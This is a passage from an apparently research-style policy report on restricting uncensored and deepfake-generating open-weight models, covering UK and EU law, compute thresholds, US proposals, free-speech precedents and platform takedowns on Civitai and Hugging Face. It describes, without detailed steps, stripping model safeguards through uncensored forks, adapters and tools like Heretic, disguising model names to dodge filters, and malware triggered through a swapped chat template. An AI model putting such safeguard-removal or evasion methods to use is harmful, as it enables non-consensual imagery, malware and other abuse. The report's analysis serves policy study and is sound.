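Section 99 of the same Act, in force since 29 June, prohibits making, adapting or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images of a person. The maximum sentence is three years. Possessing such a tool is not an offence under this section. A tool is covered if a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think that the maker or supplier meant it for that use. An uploader who calls an adapter "clothes remover" therefore can't avoid liability just by adding "for research only" to the description.

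The main defence is that the defendant took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool without the consent of the person pictured. A hosted service could check uploaded photographs, demand proof of consent and close accounts. Someone who publishes weights cannot do any of this after they are downloaded, so the defence looks much harder to use for an open model. A court might also find that publishing the weights was itself unreasonable.

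The European Union's ban covers undressing tools and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU's member governments and the European Parliament added it in March 2026 to a bill mainly about simplifying the AI Act. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), prohibits selling, supplying or using these systems. For intimate images, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented.

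A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to produce the banned material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and will foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification". A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the banned purpose, so an artist who makes landscapes with a poorly safeguarded image generator does not break it.

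The wording about technical modification matters a lot for open models. If Lapwing ships with decent safeguards that take serious work to defeat, the company has probably complied. If loading a small adapter is enough to defeat them, compliance depends on whether that counts as "significant" modification. The preamble lists suitable safeguards, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. It also makes the duty to correct later misuse depend on how the provider distributes the system, and it mentions open-source releases, apparently because nobody can recall released weights.

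Hobbyists may fall outside the EU ban. The AI Act defines supply to the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, and its definition of a user excludes purely personal use. It also treats a model as one component of an AI system, which needs other parts, such as an interface. A hobbyist who uploads an undressing adapter on its own could therefore argue that he has supplied no system and run no business. That argument would fail in Britain, where the ban covers electronic information and doesn't mention commerce.

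The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027 and could clarify how much modification is "significant".

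Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the first day of the EU's ban on sexualised deepfakes, according to figures from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which Politico reported and UA.News summarises in *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators, and another eleven countries had appointed only temporary ones. One day is too short to judge the law, but the missing regulators suggest a slow start.

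On the same day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping undressing apps from spreading. These companies have offices in Europe and a lot to lose, unlike many of the people who make the apps. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to push large companies towards better safeguards. According to the article, the ban may not work well against sites hosted outside the EU.

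### Who has been prosecuted

The British convictions reported so far concern images, not models. In June 2026 Harry Geddes became the first person in Kent convicted of creating intimate AI images without consent, according to UKNIP's *Strood Man First in Kent Convicted for Creating AI Deepfake Sex Images* (2026). He had uploaded photographs from social media to AI platforms. A court jailed a north London man for two years and four months for making sexual AI images from his own photographs of local women and children, many of whom he had photographed in a park beside his home. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekayla çocuk istismarına verilen 2 yıllık cezaya tepki gösterildi* quotes Metropolitan Police head Mark Rowley criticising the courts for letting the man return to that home while he awaited judgment.

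News outlets do not appear to have reported any conviction for making or supplying a generator. Prosecutors could not have obtained one under section 72 while it was not in force, and section 99 is only five months old.

Police caught Geddes because monitoring software on his phone detected the pictures. He was already under a court order because of an earlier conviction. Police would get no such warning about someone running Lapwing on an unmonitored home computer. A ban on possessing generators may therefore be most useful as an extra charge against people whose devices police have already searched. That is worthwhile, but it is a much smaller effect than stopping the files from spreading.

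### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU has no general ban on modifying models, but it gives some modifiers the duties of a developer under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose AI models. These are models that can do many different tasks, and the rough test is whether training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. A company that significantly changes such a model's generality, capabilities or risk becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission presumes that a change is significant if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

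A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is there because each weight takes part in about six operations per token, two to process the text and four to work out how the weight should change.

Suppose Plover's developer trained its 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. That took about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and a third of it is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. The Welsh technician has 5,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, or 15 million tokens in all. Her fine-tuning takes

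$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{7}) = 7.2 \times 10^{17}$$

operations, which is a millionth of the original training. She would need about 330,000 times as much computing to reach the threshold. With notes of the same length, that would mean some 1.7 billion of them, or more than 500 for every person in Wales. An adapter takes even less computing, since the software doesn't have to work out changes to the original weights.

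If the technician does not know how much computing Plover's developer used and cannot estimate it, she uses a third of $10^{23}$ instead, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. That is $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, still about 46,000 times her total. For models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most powerful ones, the fallback is a third of $10^{25}$.

The same calculation gives similar results for models other than Plover. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines' examples include small models of 600 million to 3.8 billion weights, which took between $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train. A third of even the lowest figure is far more than a typical fine-tune uses. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI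 models* (2025) says the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify.

Dangerous modifications can be among those that need the least computing. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the biology they had filtered out, they used 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training, about one six-hundredth of the threshold. Their model was too small for the rules to apply anyway. Heretic and merging need even less computing.

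Cursor's maker may have become the provider of a new model under the rule if it offered Composer 2 in the EU. Its own training for Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as training the original Kimi model, or about nine times the threshold.

Even then, the duties are fairly light. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the modifier has to document the change, summarise the added training data and have a copyright policy, all for the modification only. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model, however, takes on every duty that applies to such models and has to notify the Commission. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

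Technology's Legal Edge describes the one-third figure as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment, so a modification below that threshold could in principle count if it greatly increased a model's risk. The Commission might make that argument about an uncensored fork of a systemic-risk model. It would still have to find the fork's maker, who is unlikely to submit the required documents if they released it under a false name.

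### US proposals on Chinese models

The US government has considered several restrictions on Chinese open-weight models but has adopted only rules on its own purchases, such as the July 2026 order against DeepSeek. The Commerce Department drafted rules as early as the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which summarises reporting by Axios, says that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 and White House staff changes later helped supporters of restrictions.

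In July 2026 senior American officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese developers, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with those developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against restrictions, and the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times report.

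Both sides had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had pushed for restrictions on national security grounds, sell access to closed models that compete with the free Chinese ones. Nvidia, on the other side, sells chips for running either kind. Their arguments may still be right, but evidence for the security claims needs to come from someone other than OpenAI and Anthropic.

Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would issue vague warnings about Chinese models instead of banning them, and that companies in regulated industries would then avoid the models because of the legal risk. He thought that scaring the largest cloud companies out of offering the models would go too far, because "this will just drive startups to sketchier providers". He did not oppose all pressure, and believed there was a "happy middle ground".

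His prediction of displacement seems plausible. If the large American cloud companies dropped Kimi, a start-up could still download the weights and rent machines from a small company with weaker security, or send its data to a service in China. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, to keep its data separate. A ban on cloud companies hosting these models could end that arrangement. No such ban has happened, so there is no evidence yet of how many start-ups would move to other hosts and how many would switch to an American model.

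By November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies using Chinese models to disclose it on their websites, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. The plan appealed to officials because it might discourage companies from using the models without angering industry or Beijing as a ban would.

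A disclosure rule would need to define "Chinese model", which is difficult for forks. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it describes as "substantially retrained", and Cursor did most of the training behind Composer 2 itself. If every descendant of a Chinese model counted, the rule would cover a large part of the world's open models, including the roughly half of new uncensored repositories that 10a Labs traced to Chinese originals. If enough retraining made a model American, somebody would have to set a threshold and measure whether a model meets it. Either rule would depend on companies' honesty, since outsiders can't easily inspect a model that a company runs privately.

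Congress might go further and regulate models by danger instead of origin. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that three senators were negotiating a draft in September 2026 that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

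The draft would cover only the most advanced models, so it would miss the technician's fork and nearly everything else on Hugging Face. It could still affect forks indirectly, because nobody can fork a model whose weights are never released. Blocking a release also avoids most of the problems of tracing copies. But the government would need to recognise the danger in advance, and an American law could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China.

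### Export rules and published weights

Export rules usually exempt material that is already public. A US rule of January 2025 put model weights under export control for the first time. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, except those whose weights the developer had published. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. In May 2025 the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

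China's draft export controls of October 2026 have a similar exemption. They cover 23 AI technologies but leave out anything already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. If the final version keeps these terms, it won't affect existing forks of Qwen or Kimi, but it could delay or prevent the release of future models that people could modify.

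The exemption for published material is partly practical, since export officers can do little about a file on a public website. It also creates an odd incentive to publish, because a company may need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign customer but not to release the same weights to everyone.

### Whether weights count as speech

A US ban on publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The main precedents come from disputes over computer code around 2000.

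The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges held that his source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected expression. It found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because it gave officials too much discretion over publication. The opinion is influential but not binding, because the court later withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before any rehearing took place.

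In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court agreed that source code is protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had published a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

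Weights are further from ordinary speech than any of these programs. People don't read billions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks, and the *Bernstein* panel stressed that its ruling did not cover all software. Courts would probably still give weights some protection, because researchers publish them for others to study and a model's main output is often text. Under *Corley*, however, a law aimed at their function needs only to serve an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

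### Whether a narrow ban would survive

In the United States, a ban on supplying models made for child sexual abuse images is the most likely to be constitutional. The First Amendment does not protect obscene material or sexual images of real children, so banning a tool built to produce them would restrict little lawful speech. The ban would not apply to Lapwing or its ordinary forks. Its defenders could also cite *Corley*, since the ban would target what the files do.

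The case against it rests on images that show no real child. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the government could not ban all such images, though obscene ones remained illegal to distribute. In October 2026 a federal appeal court went further in *United States v. Anderegg*, holding that a person may possess AI-generated abuse images at home if the images show no real person and never leave the house. The judge, John Z. Lee, seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to reconsider its precedents (Gullon-Scott, 2026, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*).

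If someone may keep the images, it is harder to justify jailing him for keeping the tool that made them. Prosecutors could reply that the same tool can produce images of real children. A ban on supplying such tools would probably survive in court, but a ban on possessing them at home might not, at least while *Anderegg* stands. Section 72 covers both supply and possession, so Congress could not safely copy it. Gullon-Scott argues that Britain has no real counterpart to the constitutional rule behind the American decision. In the preamble to the EU regulation, legislators defend its ban as a proportionate limit on free expression because the definitions are narrow, but courts have yet to test that view.

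A ban on uncensored language models would be much more vulnerable in court because it would single out models for the content they produce, and courts are far stricter with laws that depend on the content of speech. The government could cite a strong interest in preventing attacks. A challenger could respond that models with their guardrails in place gave most of the useful answers in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, and ask why the law restricts only uncensored models. Security researchers and police trainers who use uncensored models would make sympathetic plaintiffs.

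The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling of January 2025 is a precedent in favour of restrictions based on origin. The Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned in the United States, relying on the danger that China could collect data about millions of Americans. That reasoning would apply quite well to a Chinese company's hosted service but badly to downloaded weights, because a copy of Qwen on an American company's own machines need not send anything to China. To restrict downloaded weights, the government would have to rely on other dangers, such as hidden flaws or economic dependence. A disclosure rule would be easier to defend, since courts let the government require businesses to state plain facts about their products.

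## Removal by hosting platforms, and where removed models went

A hosting site can delete a model under its own terms of use, without a new law or a court order. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government, not private websites. Hosting sites have therefore done most of the suppression so far, and the most direct evidence on displacement comes from what happened after they removed models.

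### How a platform moderates models

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) compares the moderation policies of seven sites that host image-generation models. All seven prohibit or restrict deepfakes of real people, but only three have rules on models for depicting self-harm. An eighth site, which archives models from the others, publishes no content policy.

Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports to learn that a model breaks a rule. If someone reports the uncensored Plover, the staff can label it as adult material, gate it, switch off any browser demo of it, delete it, or close the uploader's account.

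In an early case, in 2022, the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board. He let the model, GPT-4chan, post on the board more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, the company had no content policy that covered it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested keeping the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let people run it with a click. That would have stopped casual visitors from running it, but not a programmer with a suitable computer. The staff later blocked access completely.

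Relying on reports works badly when visitors cannot tell what a file is. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files linked from the archive site to 942 Hugging Face repositories. Of these repositories, 62 per cent had no description and another 18 per cent had an empty one. Fewer than 12 per cent carried Hugging Face's label for adult material.

Automatic filters that look for forbidden words are easy to fool. Wang and colleagues found 66 models whose makers had disguised words in the name, for example by swapping letters for numbers. Four developers had pasted 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 models, so that filters on stricter sites might remove any copies posted there.

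### Uneven enforcement

The fork of GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed in October 2026 had "offensive cyber" in its name. Stokel-Walker found another fork of the same model, posted by a different uploader and described on its page as built for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers claimed that it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what somebody types) in tests. This fork seems to breach the ban on models designed to generate malicious code at least as clearly, but it was still available in November. The account whose fork was removed was also still offering several others, including an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1.

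Hugging Face may have acted on a report about one model, or objected mainly to its name. Either way, the removal limited the advertising of an uncensored GLM-5.3 more than access to one, since the same person's other uncensored version stayed up.

Hugging Face has removed models inconsistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face removes singing AI models of Xi but not of Biden* reports that a co-founder removed a model that imitated the Chinese president's voice, partly because it impersonated him without his consent. Models that imitated Joe Biden's voice stayed up.

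Civitai, the largest site for sharing image-generating models, had trouble enforcing its rules even on requests it had already rated for explicitness. Its users can post "bounties", which are offers to pay for a model or image they want made, in a virtual currency that costs a dollar per 1,000 units. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They confirmed that 323, about 7 per cent, asked for deepfakes of real people, mostly female celebrities.

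Civitai allowed models of real people at the time but prohibited sexually explicit images of them. Even so, 24 of the 323 requests came with example images that Civitai had rated as adult. The rating also covers graphic violence, so some of the 24 may not have been sexual. The true number may be higher, because the researchers screened the adult-rated requests by title and description alone. To enforce its rule, Civitai also needed to notice that a request named a real person.

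### The AI Forensics audit

Hugging Face also runs "Spaces", small applications that let visitors use a model in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes an audit of Spaces by the non-profit AI Forensics in the summer of 2026. AI Forensics collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used a language model to review the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 per cent showed any sign of checking the output for explicit content, and none checked the request.

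AI Forensics then tested the models behind nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces by asking each to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph. Seven did so without adversarial prompting.

Finally, AI Forensics put up its own image-editing Spaces for a week. The Spaces recorded each request but returned only an error message. After removing duplicates, AI Forensics had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, and 73 per cent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent were for undressing or sexualising a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7 per cent targeted a minor. Those percentages work out to about 655 and 53 requests.

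Bouchaud and Semenzin seem to go too far in calling the 73 per cent a lower bound on the grounds that they did not advertise the Spaces as sexual. People who want to remove a background have many mainstream tools, so visitors to an unknown Space may be unusual, and someone who gets an error may reword the request and try again. The result also comes from a few Spaces over one week, and a language model did most of the sorting. Still, even half that share would be a serious problem for a site whose rules prohibit sexual content made without consent.

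The audit concerns applications, which Hugging Face controls much more than it does files of weights. When it switches off a Space running on its own machines, the Space stops working for everybody at once. The lack of checks is therefore harder to excuse than the continued existence of downloaded models.

### Civitai before the ban

The largest known removal of models took place on Civitai in 2025. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports that the site held 221,304 adapters by January of that year, and that about 15 per cent of them, or roughly 33,000, imitated particular people. Using a different method, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 deepfake models, nearly all on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022.

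That works out at about 430 downloads per model. Some people presumably downloaded the same file twice, but a typical model would still have been on many private computers before anyone removed it. Hawkins and colleagues examined 2,000 of the models in detail and found that 96 per cent targeted women. Making a model took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

In April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content under pressure from card payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It did not yet ban models of real people, but it made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money from them.

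Despite these concessions, Civitai announced on 19 May that it would stop taking card payments four days later, because its processor had cut it off, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. After that, users could no longer buy the site's currency by card or start new memberships.

On 22 May Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says the site had to make the change that week to continue talks with "specialist payment partners". It also cites the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images signed a few days earlier, and the EU's AI Act. The payment companies' demand better explains the timing, because neither law prohibited sharing a model of a real person and the announcement gives a deadline only for the payment talks.

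The ban was much broader than the harm that prompted it. It covered a model of Indiana Jones, since Harrison Ford played him, and models used to mock politicians. But the broad rule was easier to apply, because moderators could remove a model of an actress once they recognised her, without guessing whether somebody would use it for pornography. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might one day let some of the models return.

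### Fifty thousand deletions and five thousand copies

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which draws on Wagner and Cetinic's data. Earlier counts were lower, at about 35,000, probably because people kept uploading models until May, and perhaps also because the ban used a wider definition.

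Civitai gave the uploaders a short time to collect their files before it deleted them. Other users, who had already begun organising on Discord, downloaded models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face, and somebody wrote software to do this in batches. In July 2025 the Discord channel still had hundreds of members looking for deleted models, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

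The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists kept a separate index on another website, which showed what each file had been on Civitai, with its name, description and sample pictures, and linked to the copies.

404 Media infers from the names that the uploaders wanted to hide what the models were for. That is plausible, but convenience could also explain some of the names. Many of the repositories that Wang and colleagues examined were bulk storage, which is hard to name after its contents. Three-quarters held files from more than one model, and a third held over 100 files each. Two held the same 9,982 files, just under Hugging Face's limit of 10,000 per folder.

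An index also helps moderators find the files. The 404 Media reporter found the copies by looking up models from Wagner and Cetinic's list of deletions, and Hugging Face's staff could have done the same. They could also have matched hashes, because the uploaders copied the files unchanged. The 3,820 files that Wang and colleagues later traced belonged to only 424 accounts, few enough for a small team to review by hand.

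### What Hugging Face did next

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media. The models were still up more than a week later, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article by the AI news site Transformer, and one produced sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. After Transformer sent the company links to the models it had found, Hugging Face removed some but left others, and did not close the accounts of the most prolific uploaders. A spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. She did not say whether anyone was actively searching for it.

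By June 2026 Hugging Face had removed more models, including the one of the teenage-looking actress. Most of the accounts Transformer had identified were still open, although some had lost all their models. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that another user was offering more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of political figures, including members of Congress.

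Politicians responded to the AI Forensics audit the following month. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content. In the United States, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Delangue on 30 July to ask how many Spaces and other tools the company had removed, and requested an answer by 20 August. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) has published her letter. No answer appears to be public, so nobody outside the company can say what share of the offending models it has taken down.

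According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face reportedly admitted a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used, but said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole site was technically impossible. AI Forensics responded with a prototype that tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual nudes. An August update to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) says the prototype found offending Spaces automatically. This suggests that Hugging Face could do more than wait for reports, though it doesn't quite refute its claim, because testing an application once is much easier than checking every picture it produces.

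### Whether the ban caused the copying

There is strong evidence that Civitai's ban led people to copy models to Hugging Face. The participants described their work as archiving what Civitai was about to delete, they sped up when the ban was announced, and they kept searching for deleted models afterwards. They had started before the ban, earlier in May, but only after Civitai had signalled that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules, so they were responding to expected as well as actual removals. Advance notice was fair to the uploaders, but it also gave the archivists time to copy models.

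Other apparent effects are less certain. Wang and colleagues found a huge spike in the archive site's collection on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules on extreme content, and describe it as a sudden migration. Everything on the archive site is a copy of something elsewhere, so the spike may only show the day on which its operators imported a large batch. "Copying" is a better term than "migration", because makers of harmful models also kept using Civitai, where they published 451 harmful models in April and 446 in May.

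Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied 282,154 comments from 4chan threads about making fake nudes. Sharing of models and other resources rose sharply in July and August 2025, which they suggest might be displacement from Civitai. But their data begin on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so they don't show how much people shared before the ban. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, had also closed on 4 May and may have sent its own users to 4chan. Over the whole period, the researchers found 156 adapters of female celebrities on the forum, far fewer than the 50,000 that Civitai deleted.

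### How much availability and use fell

The 5,000 copies that 404 Media found equal about a tenth of Civitai's deletions. This share does not measure how far availability fell, because the reporter counted copies on only one site, two months after the ban, while the archivists were still working. Many more people had private copies.

Later counts are only partial. Wang and colleagues searched eight sites, including the archive, up to May 2026 and identified 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for harmful purposes. Of the 8,318 on the archive site, 997 were still available there but no longer on Civitai. That is 12 per cent of the archive's models and about 4 per cent of the total, though the paper's abstract wrongly gives 12 per cent as the share of the total.

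In the same study, only 935 of the models were for making deepfakes of real people, whereas Hawkins and colleagues had counted almost 35,000 before the ban. Openly advertised deepfake models may well have become much rarer, but the two studies used different search methods, and a search for telltale words would miss thousands of files called "Test model".

Dedicated users seem to have lost little access to removed models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) covers 41 days of activity on a 4chan board for sexual requests in early 2026. A single archive supplied 98.7 per cent of the sexual models shared there, and the original host had deleted 63 per cent of those at least once. Removal therefore failed to stop people who already knew where to ask, but the study could not measure how many others looked on Civitai, found nothing and gave up.

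Nobody appears to have measured use before and after the ban. A fall in Civitai's downloads would not show that use had fallen, since one downloaded adapter can produce any number of pictures. At the time, 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography "at least temporarily", which is still a reasonable guess. Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), which welcomed the ban, warns that worse models may circulate without appearing on a public site.

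Newer tools also make the deleted adapters less important. An adapter of an actress is useful for making pictures of her, whereas an image-editing model can make a fake nude of anyone from a single photograph. Recognisable people accounted for only 3.6 per cent of the requests to AI Forensics' Spaces. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, 55.8 per cent of the fake images and videos showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. Some of that difference comes from the choice of site, as MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities. But removing every celebrity adapter would have done little for the ordinary people in those pictures.

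### Models that their own developers withdrew

Copies can also keep a model available after its developer withdraws it. In April 2024 a Microsoft team released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and withdrew it about a day later because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the models uploaded them again. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled the repository for VibeVoice, which generates realistic speech, after finding that people were using it in ways the company had not intended. Copies of VibeVoice also remained in circulation.

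The withdrawals plainly came before the re-uploads and prompted them. Unlike the copies from Civitai, these re-uploads generally kept the models' original names. VibeVoice and the largest WizardLM-2 model had permissive licences, so the people sharing copies probably broke no rule and had no reason to hide. This makes it more likely that the names on the Civitai copies were left blank partly for concealment.

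WizardLM-2 had been public for about a day and VibeVoice for a few weeks, but even a day is long enough for somebody to save a copy of a popular model.

### Archives built in advance

Some people now copy models before anyone tries to remove them. Pirate Face, which was running by September 2026, turns models from Hugging Face into torrents, so that people can download them from one another's computers. LLaMA was shared the same way. A file remains available as long as at least one seeder (someone who has the whole file) is sharing it.

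Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises links that nobody can take down. It lists more than 669,000 eligible models, all under the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, though Pirate Face has not yet made torrents of all of them. Eligibility depends on the licence, not on what the model does, so an uncensored fork can qualify.

Pirate Face started before the October removal of the GLM fork, and the members-only site LibreAGI built its collection while all of its source repositories were still online. Neither was a response to a mass removal of language models, because none had taken place. Their founders may have feared removals, perhaps because of what happened on Civitai, but many people also archive software because websites close. Moderation is therefore at most partly responsible for these archives, though they would still be an obstacle if Hugging Face ever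 began deleting uncensored language models in large numbers.

### The chance that a copy survives

Suppose Hugging Face and other sites decide to remove every copy of the uncensored Plover, and they find each copy with probability $p$. If there are $n$ copies and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another, the probability that they find them all is $p^n$. The probability that at least one survives is therefore

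$$1 - p^n$$

With $p = 0.9$ and three copies, this is $1 - 0.729$, or about 27 per cent.

| Copies | At least one survives if sites find 90% | At least one survives if sites find 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% |

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies per uncensored model, and popular models have many more. If a model has ten copies, a search that finds 90% of copies overall would probably miss at least one and leave the model available.

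The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all ten copies are identical files on one site, a single hash search will find all of them or none, and the chance of survival falls back to about 10 per cent. But if one copy is on a torrent network or a private hard drive that no site can search, $p$ is zero for that copy and the model is certain to survive.

People can also make new copies from those that survive. Suppose that the sites search every month and remove 90 per cent of the copies, leaving an average of one in ten. If people then make nine more from the survivor, the next month starts with ten again, and the sites must keep searching indefinitely to hold the number steady. If people make only four more, the next month starts with five and the number shrinks. Removal can therefore reduce the number of copies even when it is unlikely to eliminate them, provided that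 people lose interest in replacing them.

### Why survival is not the same as easy access

The ban made surviving copies harder for most people to find. Before it, a user could search Civitai for a celebrity's name, look at sample pictures and download a model within a minute. Afterwards, they had to know of an archive that held a copy and trust it enough to download from it.

A torrent can also be slow or fragile. On Pirate Face's front page, the models with a working torrent had between one and nine seeders each. (The site's illustrations show models with more than a thousand, but those are mock-ups.) A 765-gigabyte version of DeepSeek had only one. On a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, that seeder would need about three and a half days to send one complete copy. If the seeder goes offline after Hugging Face has deleted the original, nobody else can finish the download.

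Despite the low numbers, the torrents might still work after a removal. While the models are still on Hugging Face, Pirate Face's users can download them from there, so they have little reason to share copies among themselves. More people might become seeders after a removal, but only if they had saved the file in time, and fewer people save very large models. Small files survive much more easily. An adapter of a few dozen megabytes can be sent in a chat message, which helps to explain why Civitai's archivists could move so many so quickly.

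### Malware in uncensored models

Downloading a copy from a stranger is also risky. The security researcher who scanned Hugging Face's public models in November 2026 found malware in five uncensored ones. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese news summary, describes two of them. The uploader published them on 14 and 16 November with malicious code hidden after the end of the model's data, where nothing would run it. On 26 November he changed the file's chat template, which tells an application how to lay out a conversation. Applications that loaded the new template then started the malware, which could steal saved browser passwords, record typing and mine cryptocurrency.

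Suppression doesn't seem to have caused this, although driving people to obscure copies ought to make them easier to cheat. The five models were on Hugging Face itself, and nothing suggests that their victims went there because another site had removed something. The uploader seems to have exploited the demand for uncensored models and the habit of trusting repackaged copies. One of the files used the name of the producer huihui-ai.

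Removal could still make such attacks easier in future. When a well-known producer's page disappears, users lose its download counts, its comments and the official file to compare copies with. Pirate Face tries to solve this by publishing Hugging Face's hash for each file, so that users can check that their copy matches the one that was on Hugging Face. This check can reveal later tampering but not malware in the original upload, so it would not have caught the five infected models.

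## Measured effects of takedowns in piracy, illicit markets and online communities

There is much better data on takedowns in other fields than on Civitai's ban on models of real people. Courts, police and website owners have spent two decades closing piracy sites, drug markets and abusive forums, and researchers often have records of what the same people did before and after. Some studies also have a comparison group of people or countries that the closure hardly affected.

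A comparison group matters because behaviour also changes for other reasons. Suppose that a court blocks a piracy site, and its users go from two visits a month to paid film services to three. Over the same months, people who never used the site go from 2 visits to 2.6, perhaps because a new service has opened. The usual estimate of the block's effect is

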